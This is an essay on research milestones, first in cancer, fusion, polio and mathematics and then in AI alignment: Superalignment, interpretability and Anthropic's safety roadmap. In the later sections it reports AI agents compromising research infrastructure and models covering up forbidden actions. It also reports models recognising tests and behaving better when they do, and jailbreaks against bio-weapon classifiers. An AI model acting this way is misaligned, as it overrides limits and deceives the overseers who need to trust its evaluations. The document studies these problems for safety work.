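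Meanwhile, the federal health department (HHS) had a much more modest target of lowering the cancer death rate by 21 percent, from 200.8 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 158.6 in 2010. The country reached that level in 2015, five years late and in the same year that cancer deaths were supposed to end.

In February 2022 President Joe Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, aiming to cut the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years.

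| Goal | Announced | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | 1984 | Halve the death rate | About 6% below the 1984 rate |
| Healthy People 2010 | 2000 | Cut the death rate by 21% from 1999 | Reached in 2015 |
| 2015 "challenge goal" | 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer | Nearly 600,000 deaths in 2015 |
| Cancer Moonshot | 2022 | Halve the death rate in 25 years | Due in 2047 |

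The Moonshot goal is ambitious but not absurd. Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years requires a fall of about 2.7 percent a year, since 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.5. The rate fell 34 percent between 1991 and 2023, or about 1.3 percent a year, and at that pace it would fall only 28 percent by 2047. Similarly, Banik, Ruan and colleagues estimate in *Shooting for the Moon* that current measures could prevent around 30 percent of cancer deaths in Canada by 2050. The rest would have to come from discoveries, whose timing can't be planned.

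### Fusion ignition

Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also missed a deadline for a discovery, which they eventually made. At the National Ignition Facility, they fire 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. Its walls give off X-rays, which crush a capsule of heavy hydrogen until its atoms fuse and release energy. The government built the facility mainly to help maintain nuclear weapons without testing them, but many people hoped it would lead to fusion power.

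The milestone was ignition by the end of September 2012. *NIF has not yet achieved ignition* (2012) quotes a congressional committee's definition of ignition as a "gain greater than 1", meaning that the fusion reaction gives off more energy than the laser delivers. The laboratory's schedule relied on computer simulations. About ten months before the deadline, the physicist Steven Koonin reported that the best experiments had yielded only 20 percent of what the simulations predicted, even after adjustments. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* adds that the laboratory had raised its own index of progress fivefold since June, to a tenth of the level needed for ignition.

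It was also at about a tenth when the campaign ended, according to Nuclear News (2013). Chris Deeney, a government official, admitted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* that the schedule had assumed the codes were "a good guide on how we would get to ignition". Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of failure at extremes. The codes were most reliable under conditions scientists had already observed, and ignition was outside those conditions.

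Outside reviewers disagreed about what the missed milestone meant. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* quotes one panel that wanted the work to continue and called a deadline for a particular discovery "often unrealistic". By 2016 the government was less hopeful. According to AIP, the government saw the question as whether the facility could reach ignition in its current form, "not when". A writer in Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016) thought an absurdly ambitious deadline had overshadowed real progress.

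On 5 December 2022 the laboratory got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This gain of about 1.5 met the committee's definition ten years late. It counts only the laser light as input, and the experiment used more energy than it produced if one includes the electricity that powered the laser.

| Energy counted as input | Amount | Fusion energy divided by input |
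|---|---|---|
| X-rays that the capsule absorbed | Roughly 0.25 MJ | More than 10 |
| Laser light that reached the target | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
| Electricity that powered the laser | About 300 MJ | 0.01 |

All three ratios are correct. The first is useful to physicists who study the capsule, the second is the official test, and the third matters most to someone who wants a power station. A plant that turned 40 percent of the fusion energy into electricity would have got about 1.3 megajoules from the December shot. The shot would have needed to release about 240 times as much energy to power the laser again. More efficient lasers would narrow this gap, and in April 2025 the laboratory reached a fusion yield of 8.6 megajoules. But a newspaper reader who saw "net energy gain" in 2022 could easily have thought that a fusion power station was close.

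The laboratory was right to keep its test for ignition when it missed the deadline. In 2013 it reported that the fuel had released more energy than it had absorbed. Its managers could have called that ignition and declared the campaign a success only a year late. They didn't, so when the laboratory announced ignition in 2022, it had met the original test.

### A self-driving vehicle on a schedule

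A milestone can also change the research that people do to reach it. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, started the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on faster computers and machine intelligence. Its two leading figures disagreed about milestones from the beginning. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund basic technology and thought it somewhat futile to specify what it would produce. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, knew that Congress would want to hear about applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper with selling the programme to Washington.

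Cooper's approach was meant to guide the research as well as sell it. DARPA planned three military applications, including a vehicle that could drive itself, and expected them to "pull" the underlying technology along. Engineers who had to make a real vehicle work would discover which problems in computer vision mattered most. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective* also says the applications were meant to show the military what it was getting for its money.

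Martin Marietta, which built the vehicle, had to demonstrate it on a fixed timetable. In May 1985, only nine months after work began, the vehicle drove itself just over half a mile along a Colorado road in front of 80 officials, according to Lockheed Martin, the company's successor. This was an achievement for a machine of that time. *The autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes how the engineers combined the vehicle's vision, navigation and steering.

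The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who interviewed many of the people involved for their book on Strategic Computing, describe how the timetable affected the work. Shadows, mud on the road and the low autumn sun easily confused the vision system, and its behaviour could change from day to day. Engineers with a demonstration a few months away had good reason to adjust it to their own stretch of road, and little time to find out how a machine could recognise roads in general. University researchers, who were supposed to provide the ideas, struggled to get time on the vehicle. A group at Carnegie Mellon University built its own vehicles, also with DARPA money, and had more freedom to try methods that might not work. In the late 1980s it tried a small neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving, an early forerunner of the methods that many self-driving cars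 use today.

So the company met the letter of its early milestones, but not fully their purpose. The officials saw a vehicle follow a road, but they could not tell from the roadside how well it would drive in different weather. Demonstrations may still have been necessary, since without Cooper's promises there might have been no programme. Leighty and Lane describe a later arrangement in which DARPA developed the key technologies and the Army combined them into demonstrations for its own users. This probably protected the research better, because the people looking for new methods did not also have to impress an audience.

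A harder test would also have helped. If the officials had chosen the road on the morning of the demonstration, the engineers could not have prepared for its bends and shadows. DARPA did something like this in 2004 and 2005, when it gave teams in a desert race their route only about two hours before the start. No vehicle got further than about seven miles along the roughly 140-mile course in the first race, but five finished the second.

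### Polio

The campaign against polio has a much better test of success than Strategic Computing had, but it has repeatedly missed its deadlines. In 1988, with smallpox gone, WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The disease was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly children. By 2000 vaccination had reduced that number by more than 99 percent, but the virus was still spreading in about 20 countries.

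The campaign's leaders moved the date to 2005, and later to the end of 2012. Their next plan was to stop transmission by the end of 2014 and certify the world free of polio in 2018. When that failed too, they chose 2023 for stopping transmission and 2026 for certification. In 2024 they extended the plan again, and they now aim to certify the world free of wild polio by the end of 2027 and free of outbreaks caused by one strain of vaccine-derived virus by the end of 2029.

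The second target exists because the problem changed. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few people are immune and occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. In 2020 such viruses paralysed more than 1,000 people, while wild polio paralysed 140. If the campaign had kept counting only wild cases, it could have declared victory while children were still catching polio. By adding the second target, its leaders made the milestone harder to meet but a better measure of whether polio was gone.

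Counting cases is also less conclusive for polio than it was for smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can circulate for months in a place with no reported cases. The campaign therefore also tests sewage and waits years after the last detection before certifying anything.

People have gamed the polio eradication campaign's smaller milestones. Vaccinators mark each child's finger with ink after giving the drops, so that supervisors can check how many children they have reached. In Pakistan, some workers marked children whose families refused the vaccine but wanted to avoid trouble, so officials saw high coverage in places where many children had no protection. Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries where wild polio has never stopped spreading, and together they had 99 cases in 2024, up from 5 in 2021.

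Deadlines alone are a poor measure of this campaign, which has missed every date for full eradication and has still prevented millions of cases of paralysis. But after six dates, a donor can learn very little from a seventh about when the work will end. A better forecast would include the reason the last plan failed, such as refusals or war, and what will be different this time.

### Famous problems in mathematics

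In cancer and polio, most people agree on the purpose and argue about how to measure it, but in 2026 mathematicians argued about the purpose itself. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) explains in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI companies were competing to solve the best-known open problems to show what their models could do.

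The medallists accepted that AI can solve such problems but objected that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, they wrote, a solution to a famous problem was a certain sign of new insight, because people could hardly reach one without inventing new methods. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that produces proofs quickly and moves on to the next problem leaves most of that work undone. In Goodhart's terms, solutions had been a reliable sign of understanding, but they became less reliable when companies made them a target and had a new way of producing them.

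The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, knows how much people can learn from a problem they don't solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, failing, and discovering some useful facts about sequences of numbers. But he disagrees that understanding is the one proper aim of mathematics. Some mathematicians want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it. Gowers doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong.

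Others thought mathematicians had created this problem themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for publishing results. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, notes that mathematicians themselves chose the seven Millennium Prize problems, including Navier–Stokes, and put a $1 million prize on each. Timothy Nguyen, the other writer in Proofs and Prompts, who works on AI at Google DeepMind and so has an interest in the matter, argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, and that learning which famous problems a machine can solve is itself a discovery.

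The comparison with cancer favours the companies here. Lead-time bias raises a survival rate without any patient living longer, whereas a theorem proved by an AI system is a result anyone can build on. The medallists are right that a solution no longer shows that anybody understands the problem better, but calling it "only a tool and proxy" undervalues the answer. A proof fully meets the milestone for people who wanted to know whether a statement is true, though it may meet only the wording of the milestone for those who wanted to know why.

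The same split could occur in alignment if an AI system proposed a training method that appeared to work but nobody could explain why. Mathematicians can use a proof checker to verify a proof they don't understand, but alignment researchers have no equivalent for a trained model, and tests of AI safety are proxies too. An explanation of why a method works would therefore be part of the evidence that it does.

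## Alignment's own dated goals

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, with the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. A footnote added that this goal included producing evidence and arguments good enough to convince other researchers that the problem was solved.

AI companies have since set other dates. Anthropic wanted interpretability tools that could find most of a model's problems by 2027. OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Only the September 2026 date has arrived. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team three years before its deadline, and Anthropic has changed much of the research behind its interpretability goal.

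### Superalignment

Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan that he especially wanted to hire machine-learning researchers who had done little work on alignment.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at the job as a skilled human, and have it work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI's announcement listed three tasks for building it. The team would develop a training method that still worked when people could not judge every answer. It would check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. The automated researcher would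 then help align a more capable successor, which would help align the next one, and so on.

Leike expected to automate the work task by task, without replacing whole people. If AI does a share *s* of the work and takes up no human time, the same staff can do 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Automating half the work doubles their output, while automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. Leike wanted 99 or 99.9 percent, so the plan depended on the tasks that were hardest to automate. He separated these from writing and running experiments, which he thought AI companies would learn to automate anyway to make their models more capable. The alignment team's job was to automate the harder tasks, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

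Filan objected that an AI that is creative, can plan, and understands misalignment well enough to solve it might already be dangerous, and that people who knew how to align such a system might have little left for it to do. Leike replied that researchers could measure the system's dangerous skills, such as lying consistently or copying itself out of the company, and compare them with its useful ones. He also wanted to give it small, separate tasks that don't require long-term goals, like suggesting the next experiment after a finished paper. Training it this way might make it less capable, but it did not have to compete with chatbots.

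This answers the worry about danger better than the worry about usefulness. Somebody still has to decide whether a suggested experiment is good, and Leike said people would judge whether it looked better than their own ideas. By his own account, Anthropic made little progress on that kind of fuzzy task in 2025.

OpenAI chose four years because it thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, not because it had estimated how long the research would take. Leike did have a rough timetable. He hoped to have the automated researcher mostly finished after three years, if models were capable enough by then, and to spend the fourth on superintelligence. If models improved more slowly, the team would be late, but it would also have more time. This is a fair defence, since the automated researcher and the danger both depend on the same progress. But it means the team could not control its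 own schedule, and a sponsor would have found it hard to tell after a year or two whether the work was on course.

#### Weak teachers and strong students

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues asked how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Nobody had such an AI, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

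They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. They then used it to label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

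Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the large one gets 90 percent after training on correct labels. If the large model gets 75 percent after training on the small model's labels instead, it has recovered half of the gap. It also scores higher than the small model, so it must have learned more than how to copy those labels.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to keep its own answer when it was confident and the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. But the basic method recovered only about 10 percent when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers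 people would prefer. This result was discouraging because companies use predictions of human preferences to train chatbots to behave well.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment differed from the real problem. A future AI will have read vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at reproducing human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 was not similarly familiar with a small model's errors. The experiment also needed correct answers for scoring, and nobody will have those for questions that only a superintelligence can answer. After about five months, the team had found a practical way to study part of the problem and a method that sometimes helped.

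In June 2024, after the team was dissolved, a group that included Leike described a model trained to criticise computer code. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to those written by people in 63 percent of cases involving code with natural errors, though the model also invented some bugs. OpenAI had also offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems.

#### The missing compute

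OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the promised compute, according to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the regular quarterly budgets fell far short and that the team's superiors routinely refused its requests for extra graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI did not respond to the report. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

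The promise was also vague. OpenAI had offered 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether this meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the end. Even under the most generous reading, the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would have shrunk as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, chips that made up 20 percent of it in 2023 would make up 2.5 percent three years later.

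The team then lost Sutskever, who had protected it. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said the shortage of compute then got worse because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, Leike resigned two days after he left, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25, ending the mission after ten months.

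Company politics probably explains why Superalignment ended when it did. A team with no deadline, or one working on ten approaches, would also have suffered if it had relied on the same managers for compute and lost the same patron. Because the experiment was never finished, it isn't evidence that alignment can't be solved in four years or that an automated researcher is a bad idea.

The form of the goal caused other problems. OpenAI defined the funding loosely and the intended result even more loosely. There was no early milestone that the team could meet and then cite when it asked for more chips. The final test, convincing other researchers, would probably have led to a long argument in 2027, since researchers disagree about what an aligned system is. The leaders also lacked the power that Groves had over the Manhattan Project's money, and even a definitive goal means little when the director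 has to ask for resources every quarter.

The goal's form may also have helped. A promise to solve the whole problem attracted attention and recruits that a promise to study weak supervision would not have. It also gave outsiders grounds to criticize OpenAI when the compute didn't arrive. Kahn could not have reported a broken promise if the company had only said that it took alignment seriously.

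### An intern by September 2026

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher and set new dates for it. In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its first target date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the evidence is about how heavily staff use AI agents. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth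 a day. One team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems because so few people came.

These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, but not that the agents can do a three-day job. The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and found that success became more common between January and July. Yet people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An intern needs supervision too, so this doesn't contradict the claim, but it does show how broad a term like "intern" is. OpenAI chose the definition, did the measuring and announced the result. It would have been a better test if an outside group had evaluated the agents on an agreed set of multi-day tasks.

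The agents mostly did the work that Leike had expected companies to automate anyway. They wrote code, watched experiments run and fixed technical faults, while high-level planning was a tiny share of their output. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Leike had argued in 2023 that alignment research would gain more from automation than capability research would, because fewer people worked on alignment. But he assumed that automation would be equally useful for both. If agents are much better at engineering than at deciding what to study, the field with more engineering to do will benefit first.

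The purpose has become broader, too. Superalignment wanted an AI researcher for alignment, while the company now wants one for "deep learning and alignment" and adds that the researcher can also do safety work. The schedule has slipped without anyone revising it. Superalignment planned to build the automated researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem by mid-2027. The new target date for just building the researcher is nine months later.

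OpenAI admitted in the same announcement that it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In July, it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, separately called on companies to slow down and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

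That August, OpenAI restricted the use of a model called Astra, and the number of processors working on Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. OpenAI presents this as a lesson about controls on AI development, but it also applies to research budgets, including the compute that Superalignment never got, because freed processors don't go to alignment unless somebody with authority sends them there.

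### Reading a network like a program

Interpretability researchers wanted to understand neural networks completely, a goal even more ambitious than automating their own jobs. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared this to recovering a program's human-readable source code from the version the computer runs. They hoped that such an understanding might even reveal the safety problems of models nobody had built yet. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

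A neural network is made of artificial neurons. Each one combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes on a number called its activation. Anyone with the model can read every weight and activation, but the numbers don't come with labels. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* describes reverse-engineering as three steps: break the model into interacting parts, state what each part computes, then interfere with the parts to check that they have the expected effects.

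The first step was difficult because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The concepts interfere with each other, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. Because the patterns share neurons, a single neuron viewed alone shows a meaningless mixture of concepts.

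Researchers tried to undo the mixing with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations *x*, converts it into a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and uses these to produce a reconstruction *x̂*. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing that a person can name. Anthropic reported promising results on a small model in 2023, and by 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to some of their largest models.

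In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that researchers had long wanted something like a very accurate MRI scanner for AI, and that recent breakthroughs had put them on the right track. He thought a full scan might be 5 to 10 years away. Anthropic's more modest target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A tool could do that without explaining the whole network. But the target still lacked a test, because nobody can tell what share of a model's problems a tool has found without knowing how many there are.

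### Two teams change course

By then some leading researchers were losing faith in the larger aim. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda in September 2025, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda leads Google DeepMind's reverse-engineering team, which announced in December that it had changed course. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the researchers would now start from a safety problem and use whatever method worked. They would measure progress on a "proxy task", a stand-in for the real problem that they could test on today's models.

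The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. It had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly wrong. Attempts to use the features to remove knowledge from a model also went badly. The reconstructions never became exact, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team had been improving its reconstruction score without finding out whether a better score made the method more useful, which is the same mistake as managing cancer research by survival rates. The method did reveal some surprises, including hidden goals and signs that models plan ahead, so Google DeepMind gave it lower priority without calling it useless.

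Nanda found an example from Anthropic especially persuasive. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, took the difference between them as the direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, and the method did not require understanding the rest of the network.

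It is a good example of a small tool solving a serious problem, but it doesn't show that partial understanding will always be enough. Google DeepMind itself said that subtracting one direction "partially" fixed the test, and a more capable model might recognise tests in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

Some readers objected to the reasoning more than to the results. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people who insist on a plan for impact within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, and asked the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right about science in general, but for interpretability it matters whether anyone will keep doing the slower work. Google DeepMind said that this work should continue, as "one bet among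 several".

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if a method has to beat simple techniques that don't look inside the model, researchers will keep the methods that win, whether or not they lead to understanding. This seems true and is a real drawback. But researchers who ignore such comparisons can spend a year improving a meaningless score, as Google DeepMind's team had just done. Other critics never expected full understanding. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that people often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small factors were involved. A complete explanation of a model might be unhelpful for the same reason, though that wouldn't prevent a tool from detecting a lie.

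Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, but that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full understanding had proved difficult, and the need for partial explanations had grown. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitored only the text would miss more.

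In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to recover the activation from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the words must have carried much of the activation's information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these cases in other ways. Lindsey reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on its products, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

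Anthropic kept some basic research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects behaviour in others, but it no longer prioritises a complete explanation. The team has stopped treating full understanding as the way to reach its 2027 target, which was always about detecting problems. This change may even bring the team closer to it. But the team's tools aren't yet fit to be a main defence, so they can hardly detect most problems reliably, and at most 13 months remain.

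### Was the evidence misread?

Six weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata, who had helped start the field, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it had given up on individual neurons by mistake. In 2019 he and a colleague had found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which an image model seemed to spread the concept of a car across several neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks they misread it. They had assumed that later neurons would reassemble the concept of a car, but none do. He knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

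Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to the image model that had provided much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. He retrained the model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data, and found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

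Many neurons in language models also seem to have related functions that look unrelated at first. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function (he counts positive and negative activations separately), another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model. The models, tools and standards all differ, so much of the change may come from how people examined the neurons. He warns that his estimate depends on what counts as "one thing", and he presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

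Two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), found some support for it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, they need no extra training.

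testingthewaters objects that the results depend on the texts one tries. People want interpretability for the strange cases, where a model does something that nobody expected from reading the prompt. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary documents may not look simple on gibberish, on a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), or on a pattern the model has to learn as it reads. This is the most important thing to test next.

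Researchers could also understand most of a network's neurons without understanding the network. Suppose they can explain 97 percent of neurons, and a decision depends on 100 of them, chosen independently. The chance that they can explain all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Real explanations can tolerate some gaps, and the neurons in a circuit aren't a random sample, but even a network whose neurons are mostly understood could take a great deal of work to explain.

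### Dropping an approach across a field

If Cammarata is right, the field made its worst mistake when it accepted superposition, years before anyone changed course. Much of the field adopted an explanation that rested partly on a single circuit, then spent several years building tools for a problem that may have been mostly a fault of old models. The work was not centrally directed. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on behalf of more than a dozen organisations. Even a seemingly healthy portfolio of separate groups can rest on one shared assumption, and researchers get little credit for checking an old result that everyone cites.

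The changes of course at Google DeepMind and Anthropic weren't independent of each other either, because both teams had invested in sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's favourite example came from Anthropic. Their evidence against the autoencoders is good, and Cammarata's essay gives another reason to drop them, since he argues that there was little to untangle. But it would be a mistake to treat one tool's failure as proof that full understanding is impossible. The Manhattan Project's leaders made a similar mistake when they gave up on the centrifuge.

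So far the field has not abandoned the larger aim. Arb Research put the number of full-time researchers on pragmatic interpretability in 2025 at only 30 to 60, and listed 33 papers on reverse-engineering that year. But two of the best-equipped teams have moved away from that aim, and young researchers tend to follow them. Much may now depend on Goodfire, a company that benefits if people believe neurons are readable. OpenAI has discussed buying it or working with it, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A purchase could bring the work far more compute but leave the field with one fewer independent group.

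A field that wants to drop an approach safely could keep a few people on it to repeat the experiments that first made it look hopeless, since a failed approach sometimes needs only a better model to work. It could also write down what result would justify returning to the approach. Both take little effort compared with what the field frees by moving large teams to other work.

### Safeguarded AI

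Public funders can back approaches that companies have little reason to pursue. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed around a version of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. Suppose an AI system is going to control an electricity grid. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, such as a blackout. The AI then has to supply a control plan and a proof that, according to the model, the chance of breaking the specification is below some limit. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check, so the operators don't have to trust the AI that found it.

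ARIA was betting on one design, although it paid many teams to work on the parts. If nobody could write a good enough model of the system in question, the other parts would be of limited use. ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a single new organisation for the machine-learning side, but it dropped that plan in 2025 because general-purpose models were improving so fast at mathematics and programming that it looked unnecessary. It put more effort into the mathematical tools instead.

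This was a sensible change, because AI companies were already paying for better models and had much less reason to pay for a language in which engineers can define a safe power grid. It also moved the programme from trying to build a particular safe AI toward supplying tools to whoever builds one. Engineers could use those tools on grids and other well-understood systems even if nobody ever manages to write a specification for a superintelligence.

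## How progress on alignment is measured now

Nobody can check a chatbot's alignment the way an engineer checks a proof about a power grid, but employers and funders of alignment researchers still want to know whether a year's work has achieved anything. A milestone for measuring progress might be a task researchers promise to complete, a contest a new method has to win, a test score, or a written argument that a model is safe enough to use. Researchers can meet any of these milestones without getting closer to alignment, though the risk is greater with some than with others.

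### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets dated goals for security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and public policy. For several goals, the company also states how confident it is of success, such as "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or significantly changed, with the old wording and the reasons, so anyone can compare the versions. The company hopes that public goals will push its departments to work together, and it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because the company can't achieve it.

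The forecasts are hard to check because they state confidence in words. If Anthropic had given each of ten goals a 70 percent chance and met seven, outsiders would have some reason to trust its next forecast. But "moderate confidence" is consistent with meeting either four or nine of the ten.

One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders a bounty for jailbreaks that get past them. It wanted to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could match the combined findings of its hundreds of bounty hunters. The measure of success would be a report comparing the two sets of findings.

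Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It tried eight questions from bounties it had run between April and September on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, making 24 pairs. For each pair, it compared its automated system with the best human submission. The system did better on 23 pairs and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

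Luck is unlikely to explain this result. The 24 pairs aren't independent, since the same questions recur and the classifiers may share weaknesses. But even if each question counts only once, an equally matched system would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight. Anthropic had also chosen the test more than seven months earlier, and the humans were competing for money.

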